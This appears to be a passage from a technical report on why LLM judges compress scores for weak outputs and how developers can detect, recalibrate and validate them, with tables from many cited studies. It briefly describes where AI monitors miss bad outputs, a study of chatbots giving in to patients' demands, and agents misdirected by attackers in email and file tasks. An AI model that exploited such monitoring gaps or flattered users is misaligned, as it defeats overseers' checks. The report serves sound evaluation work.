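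Suppose an evaluator scores 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. Ordinary outputs average 7, and every score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point.

| Average score of bad outputs | Cutoff | Bad outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 84 | fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 84 | about 225 |

In the first row, the cutoff is one point above the bad outputs' average, so it catches Φ(1), or 84%, of them. If compression lifts their average to 4, the same cutoff is one point below it and catches only 16%. Raising the cutoff to 5 catches 84% again, but 5 is only two points below the average for ordinary outputs, so 2.3% of ordinary outputs now fall below the cutoff too. Reviewers then have to read about 309 outputs to find 84 bad ones.

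A lower base rate makes this worse. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were bad, a cutoff of 5 would catch about 8 of them and still produce 227 false alarms.

If the evaluator were only lenient, a higher cutoff would fully correct for it. The false alarms in the last row appear because the gap between bad and ordinary outputs shrank from five points to three while the noise stayed the same.

Instead of setting a cutoff, a developer can also have reviewers start with the lowest-scoring outputs and read as many as they have time for. If they read 100, they find about 95 of the bad outputs when the bad outputs' average score is 2, and about 63 when it is 4. General leniency does not affect this method. Sunkavalli found a similar split among the essay judges, whose severity clearly mattered for pass marks, but a test planned in advance did not show that it changed which judges came out best.

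### Finding poor summaries

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested this use of judges directly. They took news summaries that three developers of summarization systems had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and counted a rating of 3 or less as poor. These are GPT-4's results. The share it flagged follows from the other columns:

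| Quality | Poor, according to the developers | Flagged by GPT-4 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 25% | 48% | 79% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 10% | 71% | 65% |
| Fluency | 7% | 6% | 43% | 52% |
| Relevance | 21% | 33% | 69% | 44% |

GPT-4 found just under half of the incoherent summaries, and crowdworkers found only 22%. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would have underestimated how many summaries were incoherent, and would have had to read every summary it hadn't flagged to find the rest.

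The table also shows the effect of the base rate. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 3% of the fluent summaries and 9% of the coherent ones, yet its precision was much lower for fluency because disfluent summaries were much rarer than incoherent ones.

Li and colleagues combine precision and recall into a single number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-4 has an F1 of 0.60 on incoherent summaries. The strongest panel, which averaged the ratings of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet, reached 0.49 on disfluent summaries and 0.97 on acceptable ones. The 0.97 is only 0.01 above what a judge would get by calling every summary fluent.

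These results only partly support the idea that AI evaluators overrate weak work. GPT-4 flagged too few summaries for coherence but too many for relevance, where it often penalized short summaries for leaving out details. The study kept the cutoff at 3, so it does not show how many of the missed summaries a higher cutoff would have caught, or how many acceptable ones it would have wrongly flagged.

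The judges also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Newer tests of detection

Results from 2026 range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending largely on what the judge has to find.

The best result comes from *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which simulated emergency-care conversations to see whether a model would give in to a patient's demands. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a panel of three judges agreed with two clinicians at 0.96 and 0.94, and the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.94. Giving in was easy to recognize and happened in about 45% of the 95 conversations. The panel did worse on avoiding the issue, a rarer and vaguer behavior. One clinician found it in 5 conversations and the other in 10, but the panel never used that label.

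*UDHRBench* (2026) tested judges on 3,356 chatbot answers to questions about human rights. Two annotators had labeled about a third of the answers as conflicting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Most of these conflicting answers sounded reasonable, for example by defending detention on grounds of public safety. With a detailed prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 90% of the conflicting answers with a precision of 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 82% with a precision of 82%.

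That precision depends on the high base rate. GPT-4o-mini also flagged 11% of the acceptable answers. At the same error rates, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad outputs in the earlier example but raise about 1,100 false alarms.

The benchmark also left 711 borderline answers out of this test. When the judges labeled these separately, using the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of them violations, while a model named Fanar called 91% acceptable. A yes-or-no verdict evidently depends on a cutoff that the developer did not choose. Adding four examples to the prompt moved Fanar's cutoff, raising its recall from 26% to 45% and lowering its precision from 87% to 79%.

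Fanar's recall covers only the answers it scored. Its safety filter blocked 670 of the 1,098 bad answers and 449 of the 2,258 acceptable ones. If blocked answers count as unflagged, its recall with the detailed prompt drops from 26% to 10%. If they count as flagged, recall rises to 71%, with 465 false alarms. An average of the returned scores would not show the blocked answers or their effect on recall.

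Judges are worst at catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single fact and gave judges the consultation transcript to check them against. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, eight judge designs scored it below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time. When the flawed note was missing a fact, that fell to 50% to 63% (chance is 50%). When judging one note at a time, none of the designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

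Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did not make the flags useful for detecting omissions. In terms of the earlier example, these changes moved the cutoff without widening the gap. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones, so it still missed most omissions.

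Voting helped somewhat with feedback on student code, where most judges on their own caught less than a quarter of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of 14 judges caught only 19% of them. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 31%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid comments. Since about 7.5% of comments were invalid, applying this rule to 10,000 comments would correctly reject roughly 230 and wrongly reject 420. The researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four. A developer can estimate the overall failure rate by correcting statistically for the misses, but that does not identify the bad comments.

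### False alarms on clock drawings

The clock-drawing study converted scores into a screening decision, with a score of 3 or lower counting as a sign of impairment. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of acceptable drawings that the grader passes. The balanced set contained 397 drawings that human raters had scored 3 or lower and 200 that they had scored 4 or 5. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* gives the sensitivity and specificity, from which the approximate counts follow:

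| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed drawings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.85 | 36 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 12 | 110 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.31 | 16 | 138 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.28 | 4 | 144 |

All four language models overrated the worst drawings, but three of them still missed very few of the cases they should have flagged, because a drawing that should get a 0 and gets a 1 is still far below the cutoff. The more serious errors were low scores for good drawings. More than half of the acceptable drawings got a 3 or less, which raised false alarms.

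Compression toward the middle of the scale causes missed cases when the cutoff is below the middle and false alarms when it is above. The middle of this scale is 2.5 and the cutoff is between 3 and 4, so compression would cause false alarms here. An evaluator that generally scores too low would also cause false alarms, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

In ordinary screening, most people's drawings would probably be acceptable. If 100 out of 1,000 drawings deserved a 3 or less and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag 495 of the other 900. GPT-5 would catch 88 and wrongly flag 171. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary follow-up.

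A different cutoff would reverse the problem. If a clinic wanted to see the most impaired patients first and selected only drawings scored 0, GPT-5 would miss most of the drawings that should have received a 0.

### Leniency on a list of faults

Some evaluators check a list of faults instead of giving an overall impression. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, native speakers wrote a rubric for each question, with points for correct content and penalties for errors, so an answer could score below zero. One model was asked for the colloquial names of two Iraqi banknotes. It earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for errors such as giving names for other sums of money, so it scored −70%.

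Four of the five judges were too lenient on average:

| Judge | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 |

On such a rubric, a lenient score often means that the judge missed an error, and missed errors can inflate scores most for the answers that contain the most errors. A judge that missed one 5-point penalty in the banknote answer would raise its score by 13.5 percentage points, and one that missed all the penalties would raise it by 70.

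The rubric's design may account for much of the leniency. The human graders added a penalty only after finding that error in the answer, and the judge then decided whether the error was there. Every listed error was real by the human graders' standard, so the judge could miss a penalty but never impose a wrong one, and its mistakes on penalties could only raise the score. Its mistakes on the points for correct content could raise or lower the score, which is probably how GPT-5.4 ended up slightly too harsh.

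This also makes the task easier than real monitoring, where the judge has no list of errors to look for. The study had one human grader per answer and does not report leniency separately for weak and strong answers. The judges' scores differed from the human scores by about as much on the best model's answers (12.0 points) as on the worst model's (12.8), and by less on answers from the models in between (10.1).

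### Detecting a problem and ranking its severity

An alarm can catch nearly every bad output without showing reviewers which ones to read first. Suppose 10 of the 100 bad outputs in the earlier example are severe, and reviewers have time to read only the 100 lowest-scoring outputs. They would find about 6 of the severe ones if all the bad outputs average 4, but nearly all 10 if the severe ones average 2 and the others 4.

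Many checks of a severity scale test only whether the judge detects harm. *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses a judge to score harm in simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 5. To validate the scores, two experts labeled 100 conversations as harmful or not, and the researchers counted any score of 2 or more as harmful. The judge's recall was high, but its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was only 0.33 to 0.39. This test can't show whether the judge separates mild from severe harm, because changing every score of 2 or more to a 3 would give the same results.

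When researchers compare severity scores, agreement is often weak. In *ERRORQUAKE*, a 2026 study of factual errors, two judges scored severity on a nine-level scale. Their agreement across 60,568 records was 0.29, or 0.37 with a measure that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The two judges would put many cases in a different order for review, though their disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

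A written rubric can help models agree on how serious an error is. Fox and colleagues had pairs of models grade how serious it would be to leave particular facts out of a clinical note. Agreement was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one. The two tests used different models and different facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. Two clinicians who applied the rubric to other findings matched its grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade off.

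A judge can give low severity scores and still distinguish critical cases from others. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), several models scored medical answers for seven kinds of harm. For privacy harm, OLMo-32B's scores averaged 0.13 times the jury's average, while Nemotron-30B's averaged 2.33 times. Yet OLMo was the second-best juror at distinguishing critical cases. A shared cutoff would treat these two models very differently, but a separate cutoff for each could make good use of both.

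### When a high score means more harm

The worst outputs get the lowest scores on a quality scale but the highest on a harm scale. A lenient judge therefore gives harm scores that are too low, and compression among the worst cases lowers their scores from the top of the harm scale.

In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey suggests another reason to expect this. Models have seen many ratings in which a higher number is better, so they may be less likely to give a high number to something bad. In one of Padolsey's tests, judges gave an item an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant highly sexist. The essay gives no human rating for comparison, so the higher score may be the wrong one. A preference for the middle letter would also produce an average near 3. Having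 judges score the same outputs once for harmfulness and once for safety would show whether the direction of the scale matters.

Other apparent understatements of harm may come from the rubric or the choice of human reference. In *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored medical answers from 0 to 4 for the harm done by leaving out information the user needed. It gave a 0 to 477 of the 551 answers that a more structured evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 1 or higher. But two physicians who graded 100 answers with Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames the rubric, which caps a refusal's score at 1 if it refers the user to help they can actually get. Even a better judge would have to apply that cap. The structured evaluation also came from a language model, so it may have been too harsh.

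In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges approved more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did. The two clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the same 50 answers, so how lenient the judges seem depends on which clinician they are compared with.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the top of a harm scale. The study tested AI agents that handled email, calendars and files while attackers tried to misdirect them. A program graded the harm from 0 to 6, where 4 meant the harm had reached another person or shared data, and 6 meant a series of harmful actions of increasing severity. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then graded 188 episodes from a plain description of the agent's actions. They matched the program's grade 86% to 97% of the time and, on average, graded the harm slightly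 higher than the program did.

At the top of the scale, however, only three episodes deserved a 6, and all three judges gave each of them a 4. This may be because the judges were told to grade an episode by its single worst outcome, while level 6 depends on a series of actions. An alarm set at 4 would still have caught all three episodes. But another 79 episodes in the sample deserved a 4, and a reviewer would have had no reason, based on the scores, to open the three worst ones first.

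## Ways to restore differences at the low end

Weak outputs can end up with similar scores for several reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

| Fault | Possible remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too high or too close together, but in the right order | Recalibration | Tied outputs stay tied |
| The judge can tell two outputs apart but gives them the same score | Direct comparison, or the mean of the judge's score probabilities | The judge gains no new knowledge |
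| The judge misses errors | A reference answer, the source text or separate checks | A wrong reference makes grading worse |
| The judge reports the wrong number of bad outputs | Failure-rate correction | The bad outputs remain unidentified |

### Recalibration

A developer can recalibrate a judge by fitting a curve that maps its scores to human scores for the same outputs, then applying the curve to the judge's new scores. The curve is usually monotone, which means it doesn't reverse the order of any two outputs.

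Take a judge that halves every gap below 5, like the evaluator compressed at the low end in the first section, and also gives only whole numbers, rounding halves down:

| Deserved score | Judge's score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |

The curve turns each score into the average quality of the outputs that received it. This removes the leniency and doubles the gap between the two lowest scores, but outputs that deserve a 1 still tie with those that deserve a 2. No curve can separate them, because the evaluator gave them all a 3.

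If the judge uses decimals but its scores contain one point of noise, correcting them with a curve also amplifies the noise. Undoing a slope of 0.5 doubles every difference between scores, so the noise grows to two points. Two weak outputs whose true quality differs by one point are in the right order 64% of the time both before and after the correction.

*Elo-Evolve* (2026), a paper on training language models with pairwise comparisons, reports an extreme case. When a judge scored outputs one at a time, its scores rose by only 0.028 points for each one-point rise in the experts' ratings. Stretching the scores to restore the full range would multiply the noise by about 36, and the scores would still explain only 0.3% of the variation in the expert ratings.

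The largest comparison of recalibration methods shows the same split between scale and order. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 methods on five collections of outputs scored from 1 to 5, with judges that included GPT-5 and Kimi K3. The best method overall was quantile matching, which replaces a judge score s with

g(s) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(s))

Here F_J(s) is the share of the judge's scores at or below s, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score with the same share at or below it. If 10% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, a 3 becomes the score that 10% of human scores fall at or below. Recalibration cut the typical average error by 31%, to 0.53 points. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after.

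Fitting the curve to minimize squared error works against restoring differences because it shrinks scores toward the mean. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, a straight line fitted this way produces scores with half the human spread, even if the judge's original scores had the right spread. Quantile matching restores the human spread, but it makes some larger errors on individual outputs when the judge's ranking is poor.

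Recalibration can also compress scores at one end of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert-panel evaluations to correct a jury of three models that graded too harshly. The correction removed the average error but moved the scores closer together, because it raised them all while the maximum stayed at 5.

Reducing error over the whole scale does not take many human labels. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 200 human-scored outputs typically left this error 5% to 6% above the lowest it reached, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. But if 5% of outputs are weak, 100 randomly chosen labels will include only about five weak ones, too few to fit the bottom of the curve. A curve also has to fit a single task, and none of the methods worked well on a benchmark that used a different rubric for each question.

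Recalibration can change the ranking if the curve uses more information than the judge's score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that combines the score with other features of the response, then fits a monotone curve to the result. Adding response length improved the ranking, because judges often favor long responses regardless of quality. Two responses that both score 3 can then get different recalibrated scores if one is longer. This may not help among weak responses if length relates to quality differently there than it does elsewhere.

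### Comparing weak outputs directly

A judge that compares two outputs directly does not have to turn its assessment into a number, so differences cannot disappear in rounding. The comparison also shows the judge where the outputs differ.

Comparing two outputs directly can be much more accurate than scoring each one separately when one is right and the other wrong. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if a response makes appropriate use of what is known about the user. On 403 pairs of a correct response and a flawed one, five judges scored the correct response higher in 63.0% of cases and tied the two in 35.9%. Breaking the ties at random would make the scores about 81% accurate. Direct comparison was 89.0% accurate, so random tie-breaking would explain only part of its gain.

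Comparison helps less when the outputs are close in quality. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged items from a news dataset both individually and by comparison. For items whose human ratings differed by one point, comparison improved accuracy by 0 to 3.8 percentage points, from baselines between 61% and 66%. In *Elo-Evolve*, comparison was right 55.1% of the time for outputs one point apart and 64.4% for outputs three points apart. It was much more accurate than the almost useless individual scores in that study, but not accurate enough to rely on a single verdict.

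None of these studies reports results for pairs in which both outputs are poor. The main evidence on such pairs is still the study by Yao and colleagues, in which GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. Its accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. After the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on the four tasks ranged from 53% to 69% for answers by Llama 3 8B, and from 42% to 60% for its own. A developer comparing weak outputs should therefore probably not use the model that wrote them as the judge.

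A forced choice can also suggest differences that do not exist. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. When it had to choose, it still picked winners, but on many questions with nearly equal scores the winner changed from one run to the next. Allowing ties helps. Landesberg let GPT-5 declare a tie if two responses were truly indistinguishable. Repeating the comparison in both orders and recording how often each output wins is also more informative than a single verdict.

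Comparisons alone do not show whether the best of several weak outputs is acceptable. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes ranking conference papers with the Bradley–Terry formula. It argues that comparisons are less sensitive than scores to a judge's shifting standards, but the scores the formula produces have no fixed meaning. Including a few outputs that people have already marked would give those scores a fixed meaning. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a related method as untested. In that method, the judge compares answers with fixed examples and gives a reason for each criterion.

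Another option is to show the judge both outputs but still ask it to score each one. *MENLO* (2025), a study of responses in 47 languages, found that this improved accuracy at picking the preferred response by up to 18.0% over scoring each response separately with the same rubric. Adding three graded examples to the separate-scoring prompt gave little of that benefit.

Pairwise comparisons are expensive to run on a large set of outputs. Comparing every pair among 10,000 outputs takes about 50 million comparisons. Comparing every pair among the 100 lowest-scoring outputs takes 4,950, and a sorting algorithm can rank those 100 with only about 600. A developer can therefore use scores to select outputs for review, then use comparisons to put the worst ones first. This works only if the worst outputs score low enough to be selected.

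### Rubrics and separate checks

A better rubric might help a judge notice errors and agree with people on how much they matter. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of presenting a rubric. The best was the simplest, a single prompt with the task, the full rubric and a description of each score. In the report, this method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points.

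That reduction mostly reflects better models and not a better rubric. The comparison was with weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano on one benchmark and the older Prometheus 1 on another, and those judges had the same single rubric. The effect of the rubric's format is clearer when the same model uses both versions. These are average errors as a share of the scale:

| Task and format | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
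|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: single rubric | 9.8% | 10.5% | 13.3% |
| Harmful requests: split criteria | 23.5% | 19.6% | 38.7% |
| Student essays: single rubric | 13.4% | 11.9% | 13.6% |
| Student essays: split criteria | 13.6% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| Biology answers: single rubric | 12.0% | 13.1% | 26.3% |
| Biology answers: one item at a time | 14.4% | 14.6% | 15.5% |

Splitting the criteria made the error worse in every case in the table, though only barely for GPT-4.1 on essays. The researchers had weighted the split criteria using artificial answers, and they suspect the weights did not transfer well to real ones. Checking biology answers one item at a time greatly helped Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to have had trouble applying a long list of criteria at once. Asking a model to rewrite the rubric could make the error much worse, raising it from 9.8% to 43.6% for GPT-4.1 on harmful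 requests. *SoK* likewise reports that agreement fell when language models elaborated on human rubrics.

The RAND report averages errors across all outputs, so it does not show which format best distinguishes between weak ones. A format that pulled scores toward the middle could have a low average error. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rank correlation to measure whether judges and people put outputs in the same order.

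One of their tasks was to judge how well responses followed instructions. The judge could give an overall score or answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each response:

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| All questions in one prompt | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Each question in its own prompt | 0.46 | 0.45 |

When the questions shared a prompt, both judges leaned heavily toward answering yes. A judge that does this gives bad responses nearly full marks, which compresses the low end of the scale, where most answers should be no. Asking each question separately brought the answers much closer to those of the human raters. Splitting a rubric can therefore inflate scores if the judge handles all the parts together, although separate prompts cost more to run and still did slightly worse here than an overall score.

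Huynh and colleagues improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on student essays by combining separate prompts with added context and three scored examples. For word choice on one set of essays, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.55. Llama benefited less consistently, and on that measure it did worse with the added context and examples than with separate prompts alone.

### Telling the judge the mark distribution

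If a judge gives too few low scores, the prompt can tell it how common low scores should be. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 essays from the three universities in the Cambridge-led project. It compared prompts that said nothing about the grade distribution, prompts that gave the rough share of essays in each grade band, and prompts that also warned that language models compress marks toward the mean. These were combined with three levels of rubric detail and three scoring procedures, for 27 prompts per model.

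The type of distribution information explained 24% of the variation in error among Claude's prompts, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 48%. It had no statistically significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

The next table shows the best and worst combinations of model and prompt at each university. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, and the middle column shows the error from giving every essay the average mark:

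| University | Best error | Error from always giving the average | Worst error | Distribution in best prompt | Distribution in worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 | 6.95 | 10.94 | Yes, with warning | No |
| B | 9.74 | 11.44 | 13.89 | No | Yes |
| C | 6.40 | 7.02 | 10.19 | Yes, with warning | No |

The best prompt at two universities included the distribution, but so did the worst prompt at the third. The best and worst combinations also differed in the model and the other parts of the prompt, so the table does not isolate the effect of the distribution. The researchers also chose the best prompts by their errors on the same essays, which makes those errors look smaller than they would be on new essays.

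The main objection is that these prompts impose a distribution without improving the judge's ability to recognize weak work. A prompt can state that 5% of essays fail without helping the judge identify them. The project's main results support this objection, because all three chosen prompts described the distribution and the marks were still heavily compressed.

Telling a judge what distribution of quality to expect is also risky for monitoring. If a developer says that 2% of a chatbot's answers are bad and an update raises the true share to 10%, the prompt gives the judge a reason to doubt the increase it should detect.

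### Regression models of graders

A regression model can separate a judge's severity from the quality of the outputs it happened to grade. The framework by Dubois and colleagues treats each score as a reading of a continuous, unobserved value φ. Cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on divide this value into the scores on the scale. The probability of a score of j or lower is

P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^(φ − c_j))

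where

φ = β₀ + β(grader) + β(model) + β(item) + β(grader, item)

The grader term measures severity, the model term measures the quality of the system that produced the output, and the item term measures how easy the question is. A final term shows whether a grader is unusually generous or harsh on particular questions. Because the statistical model estimates the cutpoints from the data, the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

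Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data. In one example, agreement between human and AI graders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average severity, because the graders had mostly disagreed about the level of the scores.

Removing severity does not undo compression. In this framework, a compressing judge would show up as generous on items with weak answers and harsh on items with strong ones. A more direct test would replace the item terms with the quality of each output, q, and give each grader a separate slope:

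φ = β(grader) + λ(grader) × q

A judge with a smaller λ than the human graders distinguishes less between good and bad outputs. Letting λ differ between weak and strong outputs would test for compression at the low end. Separate cutpoints for each grader would show whether a judge simply avoids the lowest scores. Several people would need to mark each output, because q must come from a source other than the judge. With many human graders, the framework can also estimate their severity as a group, which helps when each of them marks only a few outputs.

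### Correcting the failure rate

Sometimes a developer needs to know how many outputs are bad and not which ones. If θ is the true share of bad outputs, T is the judge's recall and F is the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags, then it flags a share

Tθ + F(1 − θ)

of all outputs. Solving for θ gives

θ = (share flagged − F) / (T − F)

In the monitoring example from the previous section, the evaluator with a cutoff of 5 flagged 309 of 10,000 outputs, with T = 84% and F = 2.3%. The formula recovers the true failure rate of 1%.

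When failures are rare, the estimate depends far more on F than on T. If the developer thought F was 1.3%, the estimate would rise to 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. Underestimating T by ten percentage points would raise the estimate only to 1.1%. Most of the human labels used to check such a judge should therefore go to measuring false alarms.

With few human labels, both rates are uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates T, F and θ together, using a small set of outputs with human and judge labels and a much larger set with only judge labels. It restricts T and F to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which keeps the estimate from drifting to unlikely values but introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside those ranges.

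On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with other corrections. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and correcting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The method handles only yes-or-no labels, so it can correct the estimated number of bad outputs but not the proportions of mild and severe ones.

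### A validation procedure

A developer can find out which of these remedies a judge needs by adapting the study design described earlier, with equal numbers of weak, middling and strong outputs. If 5% of outputs are weak, the developer needs about 6,000 to collect 300 weak ones, but one quick human mark for each is enough to identify likely candidates. Taking weak outputs from a less capable model takes less work, but that model's mistakes may be easier to spot.

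At least four other people should then mark each chosen output without seeing the first mark or the judge's score. The judge should also score each output several times to show how much of its noise comes from variation between runs.

For each quality band, the developer should report:

- the slope of the judge's scores against the average human marks, corrected for noise in those marks;
- the scatter of the judge's scores around that slope;
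- how often the judge puts two outputs from the same band in the right order, and how often it ties them.

The correction for noise matters more within a band than over the whole scale. Suppose quality within a three-point band has a standard deviation of 0.87, and each human mark has one point of noise. The average of four marks then has a reliability of 0.75 within the band, so even a perfect judge would have an uncorrected slope of 0.75. With a single human mark, the slope would be 0.43.

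The sample has to be large enough to tell a slope of 0.5 among weak outputs from a slope of 1 among strong ones. With one point of noise in the judge's scores and four human marks per output, these samples give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

| Measure | Expected result, weak and strong bands | Needed in each band |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, before correction | 0.38 and 0.75 | 125 outputs |
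| Order of pairs one point apart in human marks | 60% and 69% | 500 pairs |
| Order of pairs two points apart in human marks | 70% and 83% | 150 pairs |

The earlier estimate of 220 pairs assumed that the true quality of each output was known. Noise in the human marks more than doubles that number for pairs one point apart, so pairs two points apart are a better choice. If a developer uses each output only once, 150 pairs require 300 outputs in each band. Reusing outputs in several pairs reduces the marking, but pairs that share an output are not independent, and the margin of error has to allow for that.

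Developers can use the same measurements to test a remedy, provided they use outputs that weren't used to fit a curve or choose a prompt. Recalibration should raise the slope among weak outputs without improving their order. If a new rubric or a reference answer helps the judge detect more errors, the share of correctly ordered weak pairs should rise too.
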